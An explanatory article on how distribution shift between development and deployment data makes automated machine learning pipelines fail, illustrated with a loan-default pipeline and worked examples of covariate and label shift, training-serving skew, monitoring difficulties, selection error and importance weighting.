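# Distribution shift between development and deployment data as a cause of failure in automated machine learning

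## What are development data, deployment data and implementation failure?

Automated machine learning (AutoML) is software that builds prediction models with little human help. A user supplies a table of past cases with known outcomes. The software tries many combinations of data cleaning, algorithms and settings, and returns the one that predicts best on cases it held back from training. The resulting model then makes predictions for new cases. Distribution shift is a difference between the old and new cases in their joint distribution, which is how often each combination of inputs and outcome occurs.

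Most machine learning assumes that development and deployment data do not differ in distribution. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023), a survey of methods for monitoring changing data, describes the classical assumption that the distribution is the same at training, testing and application time, and notes that many real applications violate it. AutoML makes the same assumption. When it is false, the finished product may crash or keep running but predict badly, and the search may have picked the wrong candidate.

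### A pipeline for loan default

For example, a lender might want to predict which applicants will default, using a file of 10,000 past loans. Each row lists the borrower's income, type of employment, amount borrowed and number of late payments on earlier credit, along with whether the borrower repaid. A pipeline is the whole sequence of steps that turns such a row into a decision. The lender's pipeline loads the file, fills in missing incomes with the median, converts the type of employment into numeric columns, passes everything to a model that returns a probability of default, and refuses the applicant if that probability exceeds a threshold of 30%.

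A person or software worked out nearly everything in that sequence from the 10,000 loans in the old file, and it then stays fixed. This includes the median, the list of employment types, the model's parameters and the threshold. Development data are all the data used to build, tune and choose the pipeline. They include the validation data, the rows that the software holds back to compare candidates. These rows come from the same file as the rest, so they don't test the pipeline on future loans, though they can appear to.

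Deployment data are the data that the finished pipeline runs on in use, or in a test that stands in for use. In *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013) explain that training examples have both inputs and outcomes, while new examples have only inputs. The lender learns an applicant's outcome months or years later, and never learns it for applicants it refuses. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) note that applicants rejected by the previous model are not available to train the next one, a problem credit-scoring researchers call reject inference. A loan file is therefore a filtered sample of the people who will apply, even before the economy changes.

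For a long time, researchers could hardly study how credit data changes over time because the standard public datasets had no dates. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2021) attributes the field's neglect of shift mainly to these missing dates, and uses timestamped records from Lending Club, a US peer-to-peer lender.

### AutoML as a search

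*Benchmark and Survey of Automated Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zöller and Huber, 2019) formally describes a pipeline as a structure (which steps, in what order), an algorithm for each step, and the hyperparameters of those algorithms. A hyperparameter is a setting that someone must choose before fitting starts, such as the minimum number of loans in a leaf of a decision tree. Many AutoML frameworks use a fixed sequence of cleaning steps, one feature-selection step, one preprocessing step and one model, and search only over the algorithms and hyperparameters for each step.

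*Auto-WEKA* (Thornton, Hutter and colleagues, 2012) gave this search its usual name, combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimization, or CASH. The tool covered the 39 classification algorithms in WEKA, an open-source package, along with 3 search methods and 8 evaluators for selecting input columns. It treated the choice of algorithm as a top-level hyperparameter, so that a single search procedure could choose both the algorithm and its other hyperparameters.

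The objective in words: choose the pipeline with the lowest average loss on validation data. A loss is a number that scores a prediction, for instance 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. To get the average, the software usually splits the file into $k$ equal parts, fits the candidate on all parts but one, scores it on the part left out, and repeats until every part has had its turn. With five parts and 10,000 loans, each fit uses 8,000 loans and each score 2,000. In symbols:

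$$A^{*}_{\lambda^{*}} \in \underset{A^{(j)} \in \mathcal{A},\ \lambda \in \Lambda^{(j)}}{\arg\min}\ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}\left(A^{(j)}_{\lambda},\, D^{(i)}_{\text{train}},\, D^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of algorithms, $\Lambda^{(j)}$ is the set of possible settings of algorithm $j$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the average loss on part $i$ after fitting on the other parts.

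Because no search can try every combination, Auto-WEKA fits a rough statistical model of how the loss depends on the settings. It uses the model to propose a promising candidate, measures that candidate's loss and updates the model with the result. When the time budget runs out, it returns the best candidate it has measured. Other systems search at random or use genetic programming, which mutates and recombines the better pipelines. *In-Context Decision Making for Optimizing Complex AutoML Pipelines* (2025) still puts CASH at the core of traditional AutoML, while extending it to fine-tuning and to combining several models. All these procedures use validation loss to guide the search, and the formula doesn't include deployment data.

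### What a validation score estimates

Write $P$ for the joint distribution of inputs $X$ and outcomes $Y$ in development, and $Q$ for the joint distribution in deployment. For a finished pipeline $f$ and a loss $\ell$, the expected losses are

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\left[\ell(f(X),Y)\right], \qquad R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim Q}\left[\ell(f(X),Y)\right].$$

$R_P(f)$ is the average loss $f$ would have on an unlimited number of loans like those in the file. $R_Q(f)$ is its average loss on future applications, which is the one the lender cares about.

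Nobody can compute $R_P(f)$ directly, as Zöller and Huber point out, because nobody knows $P$. The software substitutes an average over $m$ held-back rows:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

Each of these rows is a draw from $P$ that played no part in fitting $f$. Each term in the sum therefore has expectation $R_P(f)$, and so does the average, which closes in on $R_P(f)$ as $m$ grows. (The winner of a long search is a partial exception: the lowest of many noisy scores tends to flatter its pipeline.) Nothing in the argument involves $Q$. What remains is the difference

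$$R_Q(f) - R_P(f) = \int \ell(f(x),y)\,dQ(x,y) - \int \ell(f(x),y)\,dP(x,y),$$

which is zero for every pipeline if $P = Q$. If $P \neq Q$, the two may still agree for a particular pipeline by luck, but validation data from $P$ cannot show whether they do, however many rows there are.

Suppose the loan pipeline is wrong for 10% of salaried applicants and 30% of self-employed ones, and 90% of the applicants in the development file are salaried. The expected error is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% = 12%. If half of the new applicants are self-employed, the expected error rises to 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20%, although the pipeline and its accuracy within each group are unchanged. A lender who knew the new mix could reweight the validation rows to match it, a technique called importance weighting. Without reweighting, the validation error stays at about 12%.

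Splitting the data at random can hide distribution shift. Qian and colleagues describe how most credit-scoring studies mix loans from different periods before dividing them into training and validation sets. Later loans then help predict earlier ones, which makes the offline results too optimistic. The validation score estimates loss on a mix of past years, but next year's applicants are not drawn from that mix. Celik and Vanschoren (2020), in *Adaptation Strategies for Automated Machine Learning on Evolving Data*, similarly criticize most AutoML techniques for assuming that old evaluations will continue to represent new data.

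### Types of shift

The joint distribution factors in two ways, as $P(X)\,P(Y \mid X)$ and as $P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y)$. Most of the vocabulary describes which factor moves.

| Term | What changes | What stays the same | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(X)$ | $P(Y \mid X)$ | More self-employed people apply; applicants with the same recorded details default as often as before |
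| Label shift | $P(Y)$ | $P(X \mid Y)$ | The development file holds equal numbers of defaulted and repaid loans; among real applicants one in ten defaults |
| Concept shift | $P(Y \mid X)$ | $P(X)$ may or may not | In a recession, people with the same recorded details default more often |
| Drift | Any part of the distribution, over time | No part need do so | Defaults climb month by month as the recession deepens |
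| Feature shift | The set of input columns | No part need do so | The credit bureau stops supplying the number of late payments |

Drift refers only to change over time. Hinder and colleagues show that a process drifts exactly when its data and its dates are statistically dependent, so a lender has no drift if the date of a loan carries no information about the rest of the row. Drift can be slow, seasonal, or abrupt, as after a new lending policy. A lender that trains a model on loans from one country and uses it in another faces shift on the first day without any drift. Feature shift differs from the other kinds because $P$ and $Q$ describe tables with different columns, so a pipeline may have no defined output on the new table.

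Label shift can change $P(Y \mid X)$ even though $P(X \mid Y)$ stays the same. Suppose two late payments are three times as common among defaulters as among people who repay, both in the balanced file and among real applicants. In the balanced file, the odds of default for an applicant with two late payments are 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. Among real applicants, where one in ten defaults, the odds are 3 × 1/9, or 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. With a refusal threshold of 30%, a model that reproduces the balanced file's probabilities refuses this applicant when it should accept them. Raschka (2024) writes in *Machine Learning Q and AI* that label shift leaves $P(Y \mid X)$ unchanged, which must be a slip.

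So the categories overlap, and under the broad definition in the table, label shift nearly always brings concept shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues avoid this by tying each type to a causal direction. They allow label shift only where the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. In problems where the inputs determine the outcome, they apply the term concept shift only when $P(X)$ stays fixed. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) finds another overlap, between covariate and label shift, and removes it by requiring $P(X \mid Y)$ to change under covariate shift.

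The type of shift also depends on which columns the table has. Qian and colleagues give rising wages as an example of covariate shift in credit scoring. This is correct only if people with a given income are as likely to default as before. If prices rose along with wages, the same income buys less, and $P(Y \mid X)$ has changed too. Their example of concept shift is a change in interest rates that alters the same borrower's risk. If the interest rate is added as a column, part of that change becomes a change in $P(X)$.

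Sometimes no one can tell from the data which type of shift has occurred. If the development file has no loans above 40,000 dollars and applicants begin asking for 60,000, the file has no evidence of how often loans that large defaulted. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) states formally that a shift in $P(Y \mid X)$ is not well defined where deployment inputs fall outside the range of the development inputs.

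Researchers disagree about how often the types of shift occur together. In 2012 Moreno-Torres and colleagues left out simultaneous changes in $P(X)$ and $P(Y \mid X)$ because they considered them rarer than the other types and, at the time, impossible to solve. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review, reports that the two changes occur together in many real applications. The review's view seems safer for lending, since a recession changes both who applies for a loan and who repays it.

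"Concept drift" has two senses. In work on data streams it often means any change over time in the joint distribution, and Celik and Vanschoren use it that way when they test AutoML. Raschka uses it only for a change in $P(Y \mid X)$. Gama and colleagues use both senses. Their abstract describes a changing relation between inputs and target, but their formal definition covers the whole joint distribution. They call a change in $P(Y \mid X)$ "real" concept drift and a change in $P(X)$ "virtual" drift. According to *Learning from Data Streams* (2022), statistical-learning researchers use "dataset shift" for a difference in the joint distribution between training and testing. A system said to handle concept drift may therefore have been tested only on changes in $P(X)$.

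### Implementation failure

"Implementation failure" has no settled technical meaning. Here it means that a pipeline which met its target in development does not work adequately in deployment. It takes one of two forms. In an execution failure, the pipeline crashes, exceeds its time or memory limit, or returns invalid output. In a silent failure, it runs normally but its predictions are too poor for their purpose.

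The same change in the data can stop a pipeline with an error or let it keep running on faulty inputs. Suppose loan applicants start to enter "platform worker" as their employment, a type missing from the list that the pipeline stored in development. One common way of coding categories stops with an error, while another puts a zero in every employment column and carries on. The lender notices the error the same morning, but may not notice the zeros until the loans go bad. *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (Shankar and Parameswaran, 2021) explains that ordinary software typically breaks only when infrastructure does, whereas machine learning pipelines also fail because of their data, for example when some columns are corrupted or out of date. Because true outcomes arrive late or for only a few cases, the people in charge cannot follow accuracy as it falls. The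 fault may also lie in the lender's own code, if the live system computes a column differently from the development system (training-serving skew).

"Too poor" has to be judged against a standard. If the lender can tolerate an error rate of 15%, the rise from 12% to 20% in the earlier example is a silent failure. Had the share of self-employed applicants risen only to 20%, the error rate would have been 14%, and the shift would not have caused a failure. A pipeline can also fail without any shift if it scored well by chance on a few hundred validation rows but its $R_P(f)$ was unacceptable all along.

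### Shift and scale

A distribution gives the relative frequency of each kind of row, not the number of rows, so ten thousand loans and five million loans can both be samples from $P$. A change in size can break a pipeline even when the distribution stays the same.

A pipeline can fail to execute without any distribution shift. For example, a pipeline might judge each loan applicant by the most similar past loans and compute all the distances at once. With 10,000 stored loans and 2,000 validation rows, it needs 20 million distances, or about 160 megabytes at eight bytes each. With five million new rows, it needs 50 billion distances, or about 400 gigabytes, and will crash on most machines. This happens even though $P$ equals $Q$ and $R_Q(f)$ is as good as expected for any row the pipeline can process. Moving the pipeline to a machine with too little memory would cause the same crash with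 no extra rows.

A difference in dataset size can also cause failures that look like distribution shift. If one applicant in 100,000 has a certain employment type, a development file of 10,000 loans will lack that type about 90% of the time, while a deployment batch of five million will contain it about 50 times. A pipeline that stops at an unknown category will crash on that batch even though nothing about the applicants has changed.

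## How does a change in data break a pipeline that worked in development?

A finished pipeline applies values stored during development to every new row, in a fixed order. A change in the data can make any of these values wrong. The table shows a loan application at each stage.

| Stage | Stored value | A change that defeats it | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema check | Column names and types | The credit bureau renames a column | Execution |
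| Missing-value filling | Median income | The form makes income optional, and 40% of applicants leave it blank | Silent |
| Category encoding | List of employment types | "Platform worker" appears | Execution or silent, depending on one setting |
| Scaling | Mean and standard deviation of income | A new branch reports income in thousands of dollars | Silent |
| Model | Parameters | A recession makes people with the same details default more often | Silent |
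| Threshold | 30% | The lender retrains the model on a file with more defaulters, which raises every predicted probability | Silent |

### Schema check and missing values

A schema lists the columns a pipeline expects and their types, and may also set limits on their values, such as requiring that ages not be negative. If the credit bureau renames its column of late payments, a pipeline with a schema check stops. Without the check, the pipeline may still stop when a later step looks for the old name, or a loading script may create an empty column under that name and let the pipeline continue. *Changing Data Sources in the Age of Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (2023) notes that even a change from integers to decimals can break an entire pipeline. It describes an error message as the fortunate outcome, because other such changes go undetected.

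A wrong value can pass schema validation if it has the right type and a plausible size. If income and amount borrowed swap places in a file without headers, every cell is still a positive number. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023), an account of data checks at Meta, calls schema validation necessary but not sufficient. Most machine learning pipelines have some, and still suffer many corruptions. At Meta, a dataset can have tens of thousands of input columns, and engineering bugs almost always corrupt a few of them.

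Filling in missing values does little harm when few are missing. If clerical errors left 2% of rows in the development data without an income, the median was a fair guess for those rows. If 40% of applicants leave the field blank in deployment, the pipeline assigns the median to all of them. Those who skip the question may also earn less than those who answer it, in which case the median is wrong on average. The pipeline can also fail to run. If a column had no gaps in development, the pipeline may have no step for filling it, and many models stop at an empty cell. Shankar and colleagues describe how a broken logging mechanism can turn values into nulls or into −1, and a step that fills only blanks will miss the −1s.

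### Category encoding

Most models need numbers, so pipelines often use one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own column and converts a value into a row of zeros with a single 1. The encoder in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, collects its list of categories during fitting. According to the documentation of scikit-learn's *OneHotEncoder*, a category outside that list raises an error by default. If the setting for unknown categories is "ignore", the encoder instead writes zeros in all the columns. Depending on this setting, the first platform worker in the data either stops the pipeline or is processed without an error.

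The zeros can also be ambiguous. Statisticians often drop one category's column because the others already imply it, and the encoder has an option to do so. Zeros in all the remaining columns then represent the dropped category. If that category is "civil servant", the model receives the same inputs for a platform worker as for a civil servant whose other details are the same.

A change in how values are labelled can create unseen categories even when the customers stay the same. *6 Little-Known Challenges After Deploying Machine Learning* (Yan, 2020) gives the example of a website that adds options to its gender menu and, in the same update, changes "male" and "female" to "Male" and "Female". The encoder turns all the new values into nulls. The models can handle an entirely null column, so nothing crashes, but performance falls wherever gender mattered to the prediction.

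One-hot encoding can also exhaust memory. A dense table stores every cell, zeros included, usually at 8 bytes each:

$$10{,}000 \times 1{,}000 \times 8 \text{ bytes} = 80 \text{ MB}$$

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 100{,}000 \times 8 \text{ bytes} = 800 \text{ GB}$$

With a hundred times as many rows and a hundred times as many categories, a one-hot encoded table becomes 10,000 times as large and reaches 800 GB, but only if someone refits the pipeline on the larger data, as in a scheduled retraining, and the table is stored in dense form. Without refitting, an encoder fitted on 1,000 categories keeps its 1,000 columns, so a million new rows would need only 8 GB. By default, scikit-learn's encoder returns a sparse matrix, which stores only the non-zero cells, and a million rows with one such cell each fit in less than 20 MB. The refitted table can still reach 800 GB if a later step in the pipeline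 cannot handle sparse data and converts it to dense form.

*Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines* (2026) classifies out-of-memory kills as infrastructure problems and schema changes as a separate type of failure. Resource failures have also occurred in AutoML competitions, which a later section covers.

### Scaling

Many pipelines rescale each numeric column so that its development values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They store the development mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ and compute

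$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

for each new value $x$. Take a hospital pipeline that stored a mean body temperature of 98.6 and a standard deviation of 1, both in degrees Fahrenheit. A patient at 98.6 gets a scaled value of 0, and one with a fever of 104 gets 5.4. The hospital then buys thermometers that report Celsius. A normal temperature arrives as 37, and

$$z = \frac{37 - 98.6}{1} = -61.6.$$

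If temperatures are in Fahrenheit during development but Celsius in deployment, a fever of 104°F arrives as 40, and a pipeline that subtracts 98.6 from each reading turns it into −58.6. A schema that limits temperatures to a range such as 80 to 115 would reject the Celsius readings, while one that checks only data types would accept them.

The damage depends on the model. Suppose a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs to get the logarithm of the odds, gives temperature a weight of 0.5. A scaled temperature of −61.6 then lowers the log-odds by 30.8, and the predicted risk is practically zero for every patient, feverish or not. A decision tree compares temperature with cut-off points, such as a scaled value of 2. Every Celsius reading falls below that cut-off, so feverish patients follow the same branch as healthy ones. The tree's predictions stay in their usual range, so the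 fault is harder to notice than when every prediction is near zero.

### Model and threshold

Under concept shift, a pipeline can fail even when every stage before the model works correctly. A loan applicant in a recession may have an ordinary income, a familiar job and no missing fields. But the model's parameters still reflect how often similar people defaulted in better years, so it may underestimate the applicant's risk.

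Someone chose the threshold to suit the old probabilities. Yan lists it among the "magic numbers" that may end up scattered through production code, where a colleague who retrains the model can easily overlook it. If the new training file has equal numbers of defaulted and repaid loans, label shift inflates the predicted risk of ordinary borrowers, so they are refused under the old threshold.

A threshold can hide an execution failure. For example, a pipeline might reject a loan when the predicted probability of default is greater than 30%. If an earlier fault makes that probability "not a number" (NaN), the comparison is false in most programming languages. The pipeline then approves the loan, and the invalid output looks like a normal decision.

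### Missing columns

When the credit bureau stops supplying data on late payments altogether, the operator can let the pipeline stop or fill the whole column with a constant. Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) measured how filling in missing columns affects model performance in TabFSBench, the first benchmark of feature shift in tables. They tested four families of model on 12 datasets, including tree-based models and large language models adapted to tables. After training each model on the full table, they removed between 20% and 100% of the columns from the test data in four ways and replaced the missing values with means.

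Performance fell as more columns disappeared. CatBoost, a method that builds many decision trees in sequence, and the language models adapted to tables held up best. Performance also tended to fall further when the missing columns were more important to the model, with a correlation of 0.74 between importance and the drop in performance.

When every column is filled with its mean, all rows are identical and a conventional classifier must give them the same prediction. If 90% of borrowers repay, a pipeline that predicts repayment for everyone is right 90% of the time but useless to the lender. Accuracy alone therefore understates the damage when much of the data has been removed.

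Because Cheng and colleagues removed the columns themselves and left the rows otherwise unchanged, the missing columns must have caused the losses. The experiment is less informative about real outages, where several related columns from one supplier tend to disappear together. *Fully Test-Time Adaptation for Feature Decrement in Tabular Data* (2025), by some of the same researchers, finds that existing ways of handling missing columns are suboptimal.

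The ranking of models may not carry over to other data. *Are Tabular Foundation Models Robust to Realistic Query Distribution Shifts* (2026) tested models that diagnose disease from gut bacteria, including foundation models, which researchers pretrain on many tables before applying them to a new one. On data about inflammatory bowel disease, every model got steadily worse as more columns were removed. Removing columns had little significant effect on the other datasets, except for two models on one cirrhosis dataset. The paper concludes that robustness depends mainly on how each dataset spreads its useful information across columns, and less on the type of model. This fits the correlation in TabFSBench. Replacing true zeros with realistic non-zero values did far more harm than removing columns, which is a reason to be wary of plausible-looking replacements.

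Even a small percentage loss can matter in a live system. *Intelligent Elastic Feature Fading* (2026) reports that abruptly setting 50 of the most important sparse columns to zero reduced online performance by 0.83%, while fading them out gradually as the model kept retraining reduced it by 0.37%. After the abrupt change, the model needed 7 to 10 billion additional training examples to recover.

### Training-serving skew

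Training-serving skew is a mismatch between the development and live versions of a column, but the term is also used more broadly. In *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide based on practice at Google, Zinkevich applies it to any difference between performance in training and in use, including differences caused by changing data or by feedback between the model and the system around it. The narrower meaning is more useful for diagnosis, because a mismatched column can break a pipeline on its first day, even when the customers are exactly those the lender expected. Google's machine learning course calls this narrower kind "feature skew" and uses "schema skew" only for tables whose formats do not match.

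Two systems exist because people usually train models in an analytical environment, such as a notebook, and other people then put them into a production environment. Almeida describes this division in writing about machine learning at Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank. For example, a lender's data scientist might use a database query to compute average income over the last 12 calendar months, while an engineer who rewrites the query for the live system might average the last 12 payslips instead. For an applicant paid every two weeks, 12 payslips cover less than half a year.

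LinkedIn ran into this problem when it rebuilt the system that ranks posts in its feed. The old system's shared Java code for transforming features did not carry over to the new model's software. As *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) recounts, engineers took logged sessions from the live system, rescored them offline and compared the two sets of scores. They found numerous bugs in the live system, many of them caused by discrepancies in features, and fixing the bugs narrowed the gap between offline and online results. Both sets of scores came from the same sessions, so a change in LinkedIn's users could not explain the differences. Zinkevich recommends the same test and says that an example should get exactly the same result in training and in use, so a discrepancy probably means an engineering error.

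Validation data cannot reveal a bug that exists only in the live system. *Harbormaster* (2026), a paper on detecting unusual ship movements, describes a drill in which a candidate model had a faulty encoding step in its serving code. The model passed the hold-out test with an AUC of 1.0, which means it ranked every positive case above every negative one. A later comparison on the serving path found an average difference in scores of 0.61, above the limit of 0.05. The drill used synthetic data and derived the labels from the scores, so the perfect AUC was guaranteed. It illustrates how such a bug can escape validation, but does not indicate how common these bugs are.

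Identical code can still produce skew if it runs at a different time. Suppose the lender exports its old loans today and matches each borrower to today's credit record. Borrowers who defaulted have accumulated late payments since taking out their loans, so the late-payment column partly records the outcome. The validation rows have the same flaw, so the pipeline scores well in development. In deployment, an applicant's record contains only events from before the loan. *Versioned Late Materialization for Ultra-Long Sequence Training in Recommendation Systems at Scale* (2026) states that training for recommendation systems must reproduce the exact features available at the original request, because later events inflate offline scores in a way that does not transfer to deployment.

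Yan gives a similar example from hospitals. A model predicts a patient's bill at admission, partly from the doctor's estimate of the length of stay. Someone then starts overwriting the estimate with the actual length of stay, in the same column. The model trains on the actual length and learns to rely on it heavily, but when a new patient arrives, it receives only an estimate.

Companies seldom publish full figures, so it is hard to tell how much skew hurts models in practice. *USDB* (2026), about data storage at ByteDance, says that models frequently gain AUC offline and then do worse in live experiments. It names inconsistent records of user behavior as a primary cause. Signals about long videos, for instance, can arrive minutes or hours late, so the training file contains events that the live model did not have. This is the company's own diagnosis, and the paper does not measure how much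 of the loss the inconsistency explains. Evidence from YouTube is somewhat firmer. Zinkevich reports significant quality improvements on its home page after the team began to save features at the moment of use and train on those.

Live data can still differ from development data in one way when the code and timing match. *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag* (2026) points out that a correctly computed live value may be old because the system that updates it has fallen behind.

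### Population changes and data faults

A monitor that compares new inputs with development data gives the same alarm for a change in the customers and for a fault in the records. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, separate the two by distinguishing a person's true inputs $X$ from the recorded inputs $X^*$. If the way the system records inputs depends only on their true values, then

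$$P(x^*, y) = \sum_x P(x^* \mid x)\, P(x, y).$$

A population change alters $P(x, y)$, the mix of people and outcomes, while a data fault alters $P(x^* \mid x)$, the way the system records them. The monitor receives only the recorded data, $X^*$, and either change can shift its distribution.

Their example is a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. The pipeline counts each user's recent activity by joining a table of users to a log of events. If mismatched identifiers make the join fail for some users, the pipeline fills in zero for them. In a made-up case, 20% of users are inactive, and 40% of those leave, compared with 5% of active users. In one scenario, users lose interest until 60% are inactive. In the other, nobody's behavior changes, but the join fails for a random half of all users.

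| | Before | Users lose interest | Join fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users recorded as inactive | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Share of those users who leave | 40% | 40% | 17% |
| Departures the model predicts, all users | 12% | 26% | 26% |
| Actual departures, all users | 12% | 26% | 12% |

The last two columns have identical recorded inputs. The model remains correct when users lose interest, but after the failed join it predicts more than twice as many departures as occur, because most users with a recorded zero are actually active. The failed join produces concept shift in the recorded data, although the relation between true activity and leaving is unchanged.

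Leest and colleagues simulated both situations with a real churn dataset and used importance weighting to estimate the model's F1 score, which combines the share of flagged users who leave with the share of leavers whom the model flags. When behavior had changed, the estimate was off by 0.01. When the join had failed, it was off by 0.16, compared with 0.09 if they had assumed that nothing had happened. A correction that works for one source of shift can therefore make the estimate worse when the shift comes from the other.

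For the same reason, a population change may call for retraining the model or recalibrating its probabilities, whereas a failed join needs an engineer to fix it. Retraining on the faulty table would teach the model that a recorded zero means a 17% chance of leaving. Once the engineer fixed the join, the model would underestimate the risk for users who really are inactive. Shankar and colleagues give the example of a Facebook app release that breaks audio. Models retrain on the corrupted audio features, and their performance suffers again after the audio returns.

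Besides failed joins, the causes of failure that Leest and colleagues list include missing fields, snapshots that fail to refresh, delayed event streams, changed mappings (such as a new lookup from payment codes to payment types) and updates that alter several columns together. The size of the visible change does not reliably indicate how much harm it does. They note that a failed join can empty a whole group of columns with little effect, while a short delay in another column can badly damage the predictions. Counterfactual model testing, which reproduces the fault on old labelled data, is one way to estimate the harm.

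### Why silent failures last

Outcomes can also arrive too late to expose bad predictions in fields other than lending. Leest and colleagues give the example of fraud, which a bank may confirm only after an investigation or a disputed payment. A music service knows that a subscriber has left only after a period of inactivity. If a lender defines default as three missed monthly payments, a loan granted in January with a first payment in February cannot count as a default before April. If the pipeline broke in January and the lender grants 1,000 loans a month, it makes about 3,000 decisions with a broken pipeline before the first default can appear.

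The earliest outcomes also form a biased sample. By April the lender has learned about the fastest defaulters, while borrowers who will repay in full are still paying. The lender has to wait for a complete group of loans to mature, or adjust for those still open, before it can compare the error rate with the one from development.

In the meantime, operators watch the inputs, but Shankar and Parameswaran explain why this works badly. A common method is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two samples. With 1,000 columns and a 5% significance level, about 50 tests will raise an alarm each time even if nothing has changed. Large samples make this worse. With a million rows on each side, a gap of 0.2 percentage points is already significant, though it would hardly affect any prediction. At Meta, engineers at first received an alert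 when the share of filled-in values in a column dropped by more than 30%. According to Shankar and colleagues, false alarms were so frequent that the engineers silenced the alerts and eventually abandoned the method.

Frequent retraining doesn't necessarily expose the fault. Meta's pipelines retrain every few hours or days, often faster than engineers can find and fix a bug. Each new model must pass a test on held-back rows, but these come from the same corrupted data, so a bad model can pass. Engineers also write data tests by hand, but they typically extend them only after a problem has appeared in production, according to *PrismaDV* (2026), which proposes a way to generate such tests automatically.

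Gradual decay is especially easy to miss because the pipeline performs almost as well each day as it did the day before. Zinkevich reports that the Google Play app store once used a table that had not been updated for six months. Refreshing the table alone raised the app install rate by 2%.

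## Does automated model search make the problem worse?

The failures described so far affect a pipeline that somebody has already chosen. AutoML also chooses the pipeline, by comparing candidates on development data. After a shift, a lender's pipeline can therefore perform worse than it did in development and also worse than a candidate that AutoML rejected.

Let $\hat f$ be the pipeline that the search returns, and $f^*$ the candidate with the lowest loss in deployment. Then

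$$\text{deterioration} = R_Q(\hat f) - R_P(\hat f), \qquad \text{selection error} = R_Q(\hat f) - R_Q(f^*).$$

Both compare the same deployment loss with a baseline, so adding them together would count some of the harm twice.

### Picking the wrong pipeline

Suppose returning customers (group 1) make up 90% of a lender's development data and first-time applicants (group 2) the other 10%. After an advertising campaign, 60% of applicants are first-timers. The search is down to two pipelines with these error rates:

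| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Development (90% / 10%) | Deployment (40% / 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline A | 5% | 30% | 7.5% | 20% |
| Pipeline B | 8% | 12% | 8.4% | 10.4% |

The search returns model A, whose error rises by 12.5 percentage points to 20% in deployment. Model B's error would have risen by only 2 points, to 10.4%, so the selection error is 9.6 points. More validation rows from the same file would not help, because A really is better on that file.

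A smaller shift can cause deterioration without any selection error. If a share $q$ of applicants are first-timers, A's error is 5% + 25$q$ points and B's is 8% + 4$q$ points. The two errors are equal at $q = 1/7$, or about 14%. When first-timers are 12% of applicants, A has deteriorated slightly but is still the better choice.

In *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes of rank in drug and protein data. They trained 48 neural networks with different settings, such as width and learning rate, and ranked them once by validation loss and once by deployment loss. They compared the rankings using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

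On one molecular dataset, the network with the best validation loss had a deployment error of 0.351 when the data were split randomly and 0.432 when the deployment molecules had different core structures from those in development. Validation was still a useful guide, since the correlation between validation and deployment rankings stayed between 0.44 and 0.77 across the molecular tasks.

On two protein tasks the correlation was close to zero (0.01 and −0.10). In the task with −0.10, every protein variant in the deployment data was fitter than the fittest one in development. The best network for deployment was four times as wide as the one selected by validation and had about twice its learning rate. The selected network had a mean squared error of 22.92, compared with 20.58 for the best one, a selection error of about 11%. In 18 of 20 repetitions of the other task, none of the usable networks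 beat a constant prediction of the training average. The correlation of 0.01 is therefore less concerning, because those repetitions had no good network to select.

Results for other kinds of data vary just as much. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) notes that researchers have found a strong correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data in some cases, and no correlation or a negative one in others. It concludes that validation data from a different distribution is not, in general, a reliable basis for choosing a model.

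Nagarsekar and colleagues hoped that properties of the trained network, such as the curvature of its loss, could replace validation where validation fails. They found no consistent gain. On one protein task, their own measure favored networks in which nearly all units were dead and the output was almost constant.

### Importance weighting

Importance weighting can prevent this selection error if the lender knows the new mix of applicants. As Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, show, the correction follows from rewriting the deployment loss:

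$$
\begin{aligned}
R_Q(f) &= \iint \ell(f(x),y)\,Q(y \mid x)\,Q(x)\,dy\,dx \\
&= \iint \ell(f(x),y)\,P(y \mid x)\,\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\,P(x)\,dy\,dx \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{P}\left[w(X)\,\ell(f(X),Y)\right], \qquad w(x) = \frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line replaces $Q(y \mid x)$ with $P(y \mid x)$, because the two are equal under covariate shift, and multiplies and divides by $P(x)$. The last line is an average over development data, so the lender can estimate it from rows with known outcomes.

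In the example, each returning customer gets a weight of 0.4/0.9 = 0.444 and each first-time applicant a weight of 0.6/0.1 = 6. Among 1,000 validation rows, A makes 45 errors on the 900 returning customers and 30 on the 100 first-timers. Its weighted error is

$$\frac{45 \times 0.444 + 30 \times 6}{1000} = \frac{20 + 180}{1000} = 20\%,$$

which is its deployment error. The same calculation gives 10.4% for B, so the search now returns B, without a single labelled case from deployment.

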